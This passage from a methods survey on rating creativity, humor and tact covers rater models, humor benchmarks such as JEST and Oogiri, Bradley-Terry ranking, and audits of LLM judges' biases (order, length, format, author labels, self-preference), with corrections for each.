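| 1 | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1% | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 43% | 57% |

Rater 2 usually gives the strong poem a low score, but the model adjusts for Rater 2's severity, so the low scores don't count against the poem. Rater 3 is no harsher than Rater 1 but hardly distinguishes the two poems, so the model gives Rater 3's scores little weight. A plain average would weight all three raters equally.

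The model also shows where each rater is useful. Rater 2's chances change fastest around θ = 1.5, so this rater helps separate good poems from excellent ones but is almost no help with poor ones. Alpha gives one reliability for the whole set, whereas judge response theory can show that a panel measures strong poems more precisely than weak ones. It can also work when each rater has scored only some of the items, if the raters share enough items to put their severity on a common scale.

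These gains require more data, because the software must estimate at least two numbers for every rater and one for every poem. Eight raters and 30 artworks would give only rough estimates. Another obstacle is that many researchers don't know the method. *Item Response Theory for Creativity Measurement* (Myszkowski, 2024) describes item response theory as a key advance but finds it largely absent from curricula, textbooks and popular statistical software.

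The model in this form has a single scale of creativity, estimated from what most raters have in common, so a rater with different taste can look like one who cannot tell good from bad. If an evaluator pooled the ten poets with the 106 students, the students' taste would mostly determine the scale, and the poets would probably appear to be poor judges whose ratings deserve little weight. Fitting the model to each group separately and comparing the rankings would avoid this, but the evaluator has to know in advance which raters belong together.

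## Jokes rated for humor by people and by language models

Under judge response theory, a rater with unusual taste can look like one who cannot tell good poems from bad. This confusion is more likely with jokes, and someone who dislikes puns isn't making a mistake. Evaluators of humor have to find out how much of the disagreement between raters comes from taste, and then decide whether to average out those differences.

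### Separating taste from noise

Suppose four people rate a pun and a dark joke from 1 to 7, and rate both again a month later.

| Rater | Pun, first time | Pun, second time | Dark joke, first time | Dark joke, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

No score moved by more than a point between the first round and the second, which rules out guessing. An evaluator who saw only the first round might think the raters were guessing, because the two jokes have the same average and the panel's ICC is therefore no higher than zero.

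Half the squared difference between a rater's two scores for a joke estimates the noise variance, which averages 0.25 over all eight cases. To estimate the variance due to taste, we average each rater's two scores for each joke, then remove differences in leniency and in the jokes' overall means. The remaining variance is 12.08. Because each average contains two scores, this still includes half the noise variance, or 0.125. Subtracting it leaves about 11.96 for taste, which in this example is almost 50 times the noise variance.

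Repeat ratings are less trustworthy for jokes than for most items. A joke may lose its surprise on a second reading, and a rater who remembers the first score may simply repeat it, which makes the ratings look less noisy than they are. Leaving a long gap between ratings helps. Another check is to give each rater new jokes of the same kind. If a rater who scored one pun highly also likes other puns, the high score probably reflected taste rather than noise.

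### When an average describes nobody

Nobody in the table gave either joke a 4. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a real case of such a split over two replies to a question about academics' hobbies, one of which lists "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol". Of seven people, three found the list more humorous, three chose the other reply and one was undecided. Of 21 LLM judges, 15 chose the list and six were undecided. The judges' votes alone would have hidden the even split among the people, although seven people are too few to show how a larger audience would divide.

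Some researchers want to average out such disagreement. For *Oogiri-Master*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) collected votes on Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give witty answers to a prompt. Their 908 prompts have about 96 answers each, and the website hides the vote counts until voting ends, so earlier votes can't influence later ones. With about 100 judges per prompt, individual quirks should largely cancel out. Even so, the favorite answer to a prompt received only about 10 of 172 votes on average.

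Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, want to keep the disagreement between raters. They describe humor labels as "samples from a preference distribution" rather than objective truth. They trained models to predict which of two jokes people would prefer. A model trained on Reddit votes predicted other Reddit preferences with 83% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 52% and 51% on two other collections, where guessing would give 50%. The collections differ in their jokes as well as their audiences, so taste may not explain the whole drop.

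A Japanese-language paper on the Oogiri votes avoids this problem because its voters chose among answers to the same prompts. In *個別選好の異質性を考慮した大喜利ユーモア選好要因の分析*, 村上 (Murakami), 上垣外 (Kamigaito) and colleagues (2026) sorted 276 frequent voters into seven groups by their voting histories and estimated how much each group favored features such as wordplay, length or self-mockery. One group clearly liked self-mockery and another disliked it just as much. The preferences estimated from all the voters together had almost no correlation (−0.06 to 0.06) with those of three groups, which together included 116 of the 276 voters.

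These groups are weakly separated, scoring only 0.025 on a measure whose maximum is 1. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and tastes probably vary by degrees instead of falling into seven types. 村上 and colleagues do not report estimating each group's preferences from half the prompts and testing them on the other half, which would show how much of the difference between groups is noise.

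How an evaluator should summarize humor ratings depends on the decision they will inform. A company that sends one joke to every customer needs to know how the whole audience will react, while a chatbot that adapts to its user needs to know how different groups react. Even the company may want more than an average, because a joke that everyone finds mildly funny carries different risks from one that half the audience hates. Reporting the distribution of ratings serves both, since it shows how opinions vary and readers can still calculate the average from it.

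Clearer instructions remove only some kinds of disagreement. Ranade's *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities* found that a written reference scale helped both people and language models judge how formal a text was. A scale can define "formal", but it won't remove disagreement that comes from taste, such as whether a pun is funny.

### JEST and the choice of three raters

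In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir assembled 80 short texts to test whether a language model can predict how funny typical American adults would find a remark. A chatbot could use such predictions to decide whether to smile or laugh at a user's joke. ChatGPT wrote the opening sentences and the unfunny responses, which were plain continuations. Witscript, a joke-writing program, supplied the funny responses. Toplyn and Amir then picked texts that they expected to split evenly among four levels of humor, from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny).

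Seven joke writers with over 120 years of combined television experience rated the texts independently. They had to predict how a typical American audience would react, rather than report their own amusement. All seven saw the texts in the same random order, although Amabile's procedure avoids using one order for every judge.

Each text's official score is the median rating from only three of the seven writers, the ones whose ratings were spread most evenly over the four levels. The single-rater figures below come from the Spearman-Brown formula.

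| | Seven writers | Three chosen writers |
|---|---|---|
| Panel ICC | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Single-rater ICC | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Texts rated "not funny" by majority vote | 41% | 25% |
| Texts rated "very funny" by majority vote | 18% | 35% |

Three writers with the full group's single-rater reliability would reach a panel ICC of only about 0.66, so the rise to 0.87 comes from the choice of writers. The three also agreed with one another more than the others did, and Toplyn and Amir calculated the 0.87 from the same ratings they had used to select the writers. The three would have to rate new texts to establish whether they really agree this well.

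The choice of raters also changed what the scores mean. Two of the excluded writers gave average ratings of 0.35 and 0.51, and they may have been right that most of the texts wouldn't amuse an audience. An even spread of ratings shows good judgment only if a quarter of the texts deserve each rating, which is what Toplyn and Amir expected. They also preferred generous raters because they thought a chatbot should be agreeable. That is sensible for a product, but it doesn't make the ratings better predictions of how audiences react, and no audience rated the texts.

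The ranking of the texts is more reliable than their absolute ratings. The average ratings from the seven writers and from the chosen three correlated at 0.95, although the overlap between the panels inflates this figure.

Toplyn and Amir then compared the official scores with those of seven OpenAI models from the GPT-5 family, using a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa ranged from 0.29 for the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, to 0.74 for GPT-5.1. Five of the seven models exceeded 0.60, a common cut-off for "substantial" agreement. Rank correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, and together these results suggest that the larger models are good judges of humor.

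### Oogiri answers and high marks for irrelevance

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of Oogiri, found nearly the opposite. It used 200 prompts, half of them images, with eight responses to each. Three were human answers, the ones with the most, average and fewest votes on the source website. A fourth was a winning answer to a different prompt, included as an irrelevant response. GPT-4.1 wrote a deliberately serious reply, and three language models each wrote a humorous one. Four Japanese crowdworkers rated every response from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. The three models also rated the responses on the same scales.

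The table gives average funniness ratings for six of the eight kinds of response.

| Response | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Irrelevant | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious, by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
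| Humorous, by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |

The LLM judges could distinguish jokes from serious replies, but their ratings barely reflected how good a joke was. The crowdworkers' ratings of the most and least popular human answers differed by 1.33 points, while no LLM judge's ratings differed by more than 0.25. Across all responses, the rank correlation between human and LLM funniness ratings was 0.17 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude. Among the most popular human answers alone, it was close to zero for all three.

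The irrelevant answers had won votes under their original prompts, so a judge that looked only at the answer might well have rated them as funny. GPT-4.1 partly detected the mismatch, giving these answers 2.62 for relevance against 3.51 for the least popular human answers, but it scored the two groups almost equally for funniness. Sakabe and colleagues suggest that people's judgments of humor depend most on empathy, meaning how relatable an answer is, and language models' judgments on novelty. These were the qualities that correlated most strongly with funniness in each group's ratings.

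The study doesn't report how well the four crowdworkers agreed, so there is no level of human agreement to compare the judges against. Poor agreement among the crowdworkers would lower the judges' correlations, but it probably doesn't fully explain why they are low. If the average of the four crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of about 0.71.

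### Why the two studies disagree

JEST and the Oogiri set both vary widely in quality, so this common cause of inflated correlations doesn't clearly separate the studies. JEST runs from plain statements to strong jokes, and the Oogiri set includes both serious replies and popular answers. But their bad items differ. JEST's unfunny texts are ordinary continuations of a conversation, a kind of text the Oogiri judges could also recognize as unfunny. JEST has no witty lines attached to the wrong setup, the items that misled the Oogiri judges most.

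The raters' tasks also differed in what they measured. For JEST, joke writers predicted how a broad audience would react, and Toplyn and Amir kept the three who used the whole scale. For the Oogiri scores, Sakabe and colleagues asked crowdworkers for their own ratings and kept all of them. Personal taste should therefore affect the Oogiri scores more, while JEST's scores are closer to a shared professional standard.

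Language and the age of the models may also help explain the difference between the JEST and Oogiri results. JEST uses English jokes with a setup and a punchline, while Oogiri answers often depend on Japanese culture or an image. The models that judged the Oogiri answers were older than the GPT-5 models. Yet even GPT-5-nano had a rank correlation of 0.52 on JEST, about twice the best Oogiri result, so newer models are probably not the whole explanation. Murakami and colleagues report that GPT-5 approached human performance on their Oogiri benchmark, which suggests that the game isn't too hard for language models.

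Running the same judges on both sets would separate some of these causes, as would swapping punchlines between JEST setups and asking new raters to score the results. Until then, JEST supports using a large model to sort short English jokes roughly by how funny they are, but not to choose among several good ones.

### Caption contests and a card game

The *New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest offers far more human ratings. Readers submit thousands of captions for a cartoon, and visitors to a website rate them "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) used more than 114 million of these ratings from about 250 contests, and a 2024 collection has 250 million. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) explains that the site uses a bandit algorithm, which gathers more ratings for captions that look promising.

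The averages of the top captions are therefore precise, but the tests built on them are often easy. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, a model chooses between a caption ranked in the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo scored about 70% on earlier tests with pairs of captions. That benchmark made the task harder by mixing one top-ten caption with those ranked 1,000 to 1,009.

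Collecting more ratings also doesn't settle whose taste should count. The magazine's editors pick three finalists each week. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) keeps their choices separate from the crowd's and has a rule against treating crowd ratings as the truth about humor. The editors and the crowd are two populations of raters, like the poets and students who scored haiku.

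*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied et al., 2026) tested newer models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game with deliberately offensive jokes. In each of 4,947 rounds from an online version, a player had picked the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose from the same ten cards twice, with the cards in a new order each time. They picked the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% expected by chance. Picking the card with the best record in other games, without reading the sentence, matched the player in 19% of rounds.

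When rounds were repeated, each model made the same choice about 50% to 63% of the time, which gives an estimate of the noise in its judgments. Pairs of different models agreed in 21% to 45% of rounds. The models thus shared preferences that the players did not, partly because of card position and topic, according to the study. For example, the players chose political and social cards about twice as often as the models did.

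Fettach and colleagues call the task largely unsolved, but only one player judged each round, so the data can't show how far the models are from human performance. If a second player would agree with the first in 20% of rounds, a model that agrees in 18% would be almost as good a substitute, but it would be a poor one if the second player would agree in 50%.

### Paired comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

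Paired comparison, like the card game, asks for a choice instead of a score. To turn many such choices into one ranking, researchers often use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each joke a strength, θ, and assumes that joke A beats joke B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

The gap between two strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, the odds are 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78, and the gap is ln(1.78) = 0.58. This equals 100 points on the Elo scale that many leaderboards use. If B also beats C 64% of the time, the gaps add up to 1.15, so A should beat C 76% of the time. Software calculates the strengths that make all the observed votes most probable, so it can rank A and C even if nobody compared them directly, as long as other comparisons link them.

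The model assumes that each joke has a single strength. A 64% win rate for A over B fits this assumption if every reader finds A slightly funnier and picks it 64% of the time. The win rate would also be 64% if 64% of readers always chose A and the rest always chose B. The gap in strength is 0.58 in both cases, and distinguishing them requires repeated choices by the same readers. The pun and the dark joke from the first example would likewise get equal strengths, as would two jokes that everyone finds equally funny.

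The scale can fail completely with three groups of readers. Suppose three groups of equal size rank a pun, a dark joke and an absurd joke as follows.

- Group 1: pun, dark, absurd
- Group 2: dark, absurd, pun
- Group 3: absurd, pun, dark

Two-thirds of readers prefer the pun to the dark joke, two-thirds prefer the dark joke to the absurd one, and two-thirds prefer the absurd joke to the pun. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three jokes the same strength, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. More votes would make this prediction more precise but would not correct it.

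*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) looked for such circles in a ranking of nine language models by the jokes they wrote, and found none under either of two LLM judges. The judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of models the same way, which shows that they have similar preferences but gives little evidence about human audiences.

The reported agreement, both among people and between people and an LLM judge, may be no better than chance. On 90 pairs of jokes, three people had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, and adding one of the LLM judges gave 0.43. Ajayi and Mitra labeled each vote with the winning model. If nine labels appear equally often, the alpha calculation uses 11% as the chance rate of agreement. But each pair has only two possible winners, so raters tossing coins would agree half the time and get an alpha of about 0.44. *HumorGen* (2026), a related paper, reports that three people all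 agreed on 31.7% of 60 joke pairs, compared with 25% expected from coin tosses.

Comparing jokes in pairs can still give more information than scoring them separately. Tikhonov and Ivanov described jokes by 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punchline. Predictions from direct comparisons of these features matched human choices on 64% to 83% of pairs, depending on the collection. When a language model had scored each joke separately, predictions matched on 45% to 63%. Asking a language model which joke was better matched human choices on only 32% to 41% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the paper does not explain why.

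### How many comparisons each joke needs

The Bradley-Terry model allows a rough estimate of the votes needed. A comparison is most informative when either joke could win, and n comparisons with evenly matched jokes leave an error variance of about 4 / n in a joke's strength. If true strengths have a variance of V, reaching reliability R takes about

n = 4 × R / (V × (1 − R))

With V = 1, a joke one standard deviation above average beats an average joke 73% of the time. The table also includes random pairing, which needs more votes because many pairs have an obvious winner.

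| Target reliability | Evenly matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 per joke | 13 per joke |
| 0.80 | 16 per joke | 22 per joke |
| 0.90 | 36 per joke | 50 per joke |

Each vote counts toward two jokes, so ranking 100 jokes with a reliability of 0.80 takes at least 800 votes. Comparing every pair once would take 4,950. These vote estimates are optimistic because they ignore uncertainty about the quality of the jokes each one is compared with. They also assume that every vote comes from a different reader, since a few readers voting repeatedly would produce a precise ranking that reflects only their own tastes. If the standard deviation of joke quality is halved, the number of votes needed quadruples for evenly matched pairs and roughly triples for random pairs.

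Choosing the pairs well reduces the number of votes needed. Ajayi and Mitra paired language models that had similar results so far, and used 12 pairs per prompt instead of all 36. The average rank correlation between their two LLM judges fell only from 0.89 to 0.86. With eight pairs, it fell to 0.81. But the 12-pair schedule still gave each model about 800 comparisons over 300 prompts, so it doesn't show that a few votes can rank a single joke.

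## What changes an LLM judge's score when the quality does not

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on features that have little to do with the trait being judged, such as an answer's length or its place in the prompt. Researchers measure this dependence with an audit experiment, in which they change one feature, keep the answer's substance the same, and count how often the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge finds the chatbot's reply about the missed promotion less tactful than a second reply. An evaluator rewrites the chatbot's reply as a bulleted list with the same three points and asks the judge to compare the two again. If the judge now picks the chatbot's reply, the layout may have reversed the verdict. The *reversal rate* is the share of verdicts that change over several hundred such pairs.

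Some verdicts would change even if neither answer were rewritten. If a judge picks the same answer in 90% of runs, two runs on the same pair will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The evaluator therefore has to rerun some unaltered pairs and compare how often verdicts change with and without rewriting. The evaluator also has to check the direction of the changes. If a judge favors lists, rewriting an answer as a list should switch verdicts toward that answer far more often than away from it.

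In an early audit of this kind, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own points. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Later audits covered more features. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) each tested 12 biases. In the 2026 paper, the overall reversal rate was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

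### Finding biases from human disagreement

A fixed list contains only the biases somebody has already thought of. *BiasScope* uses a language model to suggest new ones, but a feature a judge rewards isn't necessarily a bias, because people may reward it too. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, therefore uses a three-step method that starts with cases where people and LLM judges disagree.

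1. **Find candidates.** Look for features that could explain why the judges chose differently from people. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the team used 1,830 unanimous mismatches from five public preference datasets.
2. **Measure each one.** Take cases in which people and the judge agree, change the feature and count the reversals. Because people shared the original verdict, a reversal moves the judge away from them.
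3. **Correct the verdicts.** Estimate the effect of each feature by regression and subtract it, without retraining the judge.

| Feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The average of the five rates is about 16%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lists had the strongest effect, reversing 39.4% of verdicts. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing the length reversed 36.6% of its verdicts. The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias. If it corrected the same share for lists, GPT-4o's reversal rate would fall only from 39.4% to about 27%.

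These reversals are errors only if people would have kept their original preference after the rewrite. A "comprehensive" list may cover more than the original answer did, so some reversals may be justified. New human votes on the rewritten answers would show which ones are. The method also cannot find a feature that misleads people and judges equally, since the two would then agree.

A judge can have a high reversal rate without having a consistent preference. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured whether five judges preferred longer or shorter answers. Llama and two Gemini models favored longer ones, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). These results are compatible with the 36.6% reversal rate, because extra length could have helped some answers and hurt others, although the two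 studies also used different material. Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study, from 0.10 to 0.76, and most judges preferred text with headings and bullets to plain prose.

### Order, author labels and neighboring rules

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs built to mislead them. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict of the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, in 32% of pairs, and the verdicts of four versions of the larger model MiniMax in 11.7% to 14.7%. The judges ran at a low-randomness setting, so noise probably explains only a small part of these changes. Adding a harmless but useless passage to an answer changed 54.7% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and about 13% of MiniMax's.

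An LLM judge's verdict can depend on who it is told wrote a text. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges compared two texts, each labeled as written by a human or an LLM. For creative writing, swapping the labels shifted 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 22% of Gemini's toward the text labeled human. GPT-4o's shift was only 4% for explanations of everyday questions, where quality is easier to check.

A judge's verdict on one rule can also depend on the other rules in the rubric. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave judges the same reply with one rule alone and with a longer set that included it. In one reply, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and did not suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule,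 but found no violation when it saw the whole set. The judge was more lenient with the longer set in nearly all such contradictions, which became more common as the set grew. A tact score from a rubric with 20 criteria may therefore not be comparable with one from a rubric that covers only tact.

### The rating scale

Li and colleagues had twelve people and six LLM judges score every item on three scales, from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The raters could use fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 7 out of 10. The ICC between the people's average and the LLM judges' average was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

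The 0 to 5 scale has only a small advantage. With 150 items, the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.89, although the differences between scales are somewhat more certain than this interval suggests because the same items were compared on every scale. The kind of task made a much larger difference than the scale.

| Task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
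| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

On MT-Bench, the 0 to 10 scale did best instead of worst. But each task has only 25 items, and the interval around 0.517 runs from about 0.17 to 0.75, so the order of the scales within a single task may be due to chance.

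The ICC on MT-Bench was low even though the average scores from people and LLM judges differed by only 8.5% of the scale, less than the 10.2% for sentence similarity. The MT-Bench answers were probably closer to one another in quality, which lowers the ICC.

Agreement with the LLM judges also differed between male and female raters. On the scale from 0 to 10, the ICC was 0.805 for the six women and 0.751 for the six men. The men also agreed less with one another on that scale than on the others, which limits how closely they could agree with anyone else. Six raters per group are too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general.

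Individual LLM judges were not fully consistent across scales either. After Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common range, the ICC between a judge's scores on the three scales averaged 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.479 for the small model Mistral to 0.868 for Llama. Part of this inconsistency is noise, because the judges ran at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. Even so, an evaluator who switches scales should rescore the old replies before comparing models.

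### Judges that favor their own kind

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers beyond their quality. The 2023 audit found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. A win rate alone cannot measure self-preference, because a strong model may choose its own answer when that answer is better.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate a judge's effect on a score from the quality of the story. One judge comes from a model trained to be warm and the other from a model trained to be blunt. Each judge scores stories by both models from 0 to 10.

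| | Stories by the warm model | Stories by the blunt model |
|---|---|---|
| Warm judge | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Blunt judge | 6.1 | 5.7 |

The warm judge scores its own model's stories 0.6 points higher than the blunt model's. The blunt judge also scores the warm model's stories higher, by 0.4 points. If both judges add the same bonus to their own model's stories, that bonus is half the difference between the two gaps, or 0.1 points. The judges differ far more in leniency, with the warm judge scoring 1.2 points higher on average.

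Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found much the same pattern with real judges trained to have different characters. Judges with different characters scored identical stories differently, but they favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. They were no better at recognizing an author's character when the author came from their own family. Garg was interested in language models that supervise other models, because a supervisor built on the same base model might share the other model's values and blind spots.

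If a judge's character changes its taste as well as its leniency, the stories' ranking can change too. Choosing a judge's character would then be like choosing whether poets or students rate haiku.

Other studies found stronger self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Each model that could reliably tell good answers from clearly worse ones then judged these equally good pairs. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't include its answers. More capable models often showed no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes showed more.

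The "equal" pairs are only roughly equal. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold. Three human experts agreed with the division into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Random errors in the scores should cancel out over many pairs. But if GPT-5 and Gemini both score something too low that another model scores highly and puts into its own answers, that model will appear to favor itself.

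*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer, so it doesn't need pairs of equally good answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken this effect. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

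The judges in that study favored answers from another model in their family about as much as their own. A judge may therefore not need to recognize its own writing to favor it. Models with similar training could favor the same kinds of answers. The medical result is still hard to reconcile with Garg's weak family effect, though the effect may differ between stories and medical answers.

### Which error each defense removes

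Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for the first or second answer. If the judge always picks the answer that comes first, the pair becomes a tie. Randomizing the order requires only one judgment per pair instead of two. It removes the bias from an average over many pairs, but any single verdict can still be wrong because of the order in which the answers appeared. Neither method affects a preference for length, lists or a particular author.

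To control for length, an evaluator can add it to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB + c × d)))

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and c is how much each extra unit of length raises the log-odds that the judge picks A. Suppose A's answers are one unit longer than B's, A wins 64% of comparisons, and c is 0.4. The log-odds of A winning are 0.58, and subtracting 0.4 for length leaves 0.18, so A would win about 54% at equal length.

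This removes the effect of length only if c is right. Longer answers in ordinary data are often more complete, so an estimate of c from such data also includes some of the effect of quality. Soumik's judges picked a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, and a correction should preserve that preference. Rewriting answers to change only their length, as in an audit, gives a better estimate of c.

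The simplest defense against self-preference is to leave out every judge from the same family as any model under comparison. Yang, Hu and colleagues instead asked judges to compare answers on one dimension at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Splitting a rubric by dimension might also help with the leniency that Liao and colleagues found in long sets of rules, although they report that structured reasoning prompts did not reliably help.

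### What a panel of judges can and cannot fix

Suppose every LLM judge adds one point to an answer laid out as a list. Each judge's own preferences also typically move an answer's score by 0.8 points, and random noise moves it by 0.6 points. The effect of averaging ten scores depends on whether they come from one judge or several.

| Error in an answer's score | One judge, once | One judge, ten times | Ten judges, once each |
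|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for lists, shared by all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A judge's own preferences | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Noise | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Repeating one judge reduces only the noise. Using different judges also reduces the errors peculiar to each, but the bonus for lists remains.

The value of more votes depends on the correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. A panel of k judges is worth

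k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges, which can never exceed 1/ρ. When Yang, Hou and Yang sampled the same judge repeatedly, the correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. At 0.7, five votes are worth 1.3 independent ones, and a thousand votes would be worth only 1.4.

The paper's predictions for whole panels are better evidence that judges' errors are correlated than its most striking example, Qwen3-1.7B. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while those that accounted for the correlation missed by 0.8. Panels of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%, but this judge was wrong more often than right, so majority voting would have lowered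 its accuracy if its errors had been independent.

Other results are more favorable to mixed panels. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), averaging three different models reduced the mean bias by 37.0% for judgments of sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. If the judges' biases were independent, averaging would reduce the mean bias by about 42%, so the panels achieved most of that reduction.

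The direction of the biases probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Soumik's five judges disagree about length, and averaging their preferences would leave a length preference of 0.15 to 0.19, well below Gemini's and Llama's. But they mostly agree in favoring formatted text, so a panel would keep that bias.

Shared leniency is just as hard to remove. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A majority vote reduced the largest error in the resulting scores only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Voting can even increase this leniency. If each of 14 judges independently caught 25% of the incorrect feedback, a majority of eight or more would catch only about 1% of it.

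Calibration examples, which are items that people have already scored, can remove an error that all judges share. Ahmed and colleagues used human labels to estimate the judges' bias, and the largest error fell to 1.2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct an average score in a similar way. For yes-or-no verdicts, the correction is

true share = (judge's share − false-yes rate) / (true-yes rate − false-yes rate)

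Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good replies and 75% of bad ones. A model with 70% good replies would score 89.7%, and the formula corrects this to (0.897 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.70. But because the judge's two acceptance rates are only 21 points apart, an error of one point in the score shifts the corrected figure by almost five points.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. It also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on new replies as on the calibration examples. If a new model writes many more lists, the old error rates no longer apply, and people need to label some of its replies too. For tact, the corrected average also reflects the taste of the people who labeled the examples.

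### When length and format are part of the trait

Some of these effects would be faults in any rater. A person should not find a joke funnier because it came first or because they wrote it. People can also be swayed by information about the author, as the raters in Hennessey's collage experiment were.

Length and format can affect the trait itself as well as the judge's score. A joke may stop being funny when it takes twice as many words, and a condolence message in bullet points is less tactful than the same message in two plain sentences.

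An audit of tact or humor therefore needs people to rate the original and the rewritten version too. The bias is then

judge's change in score − people's change in score

If turning a condolence into a list raises a judge's tact score by 0.6 points but lowers people's scores by 0.4, the judge is biased toward the list by one point. If both scores fall by 0.4, the judge's lower score is justified. People should rate the two versions separately or without knowing which is the rewrite.

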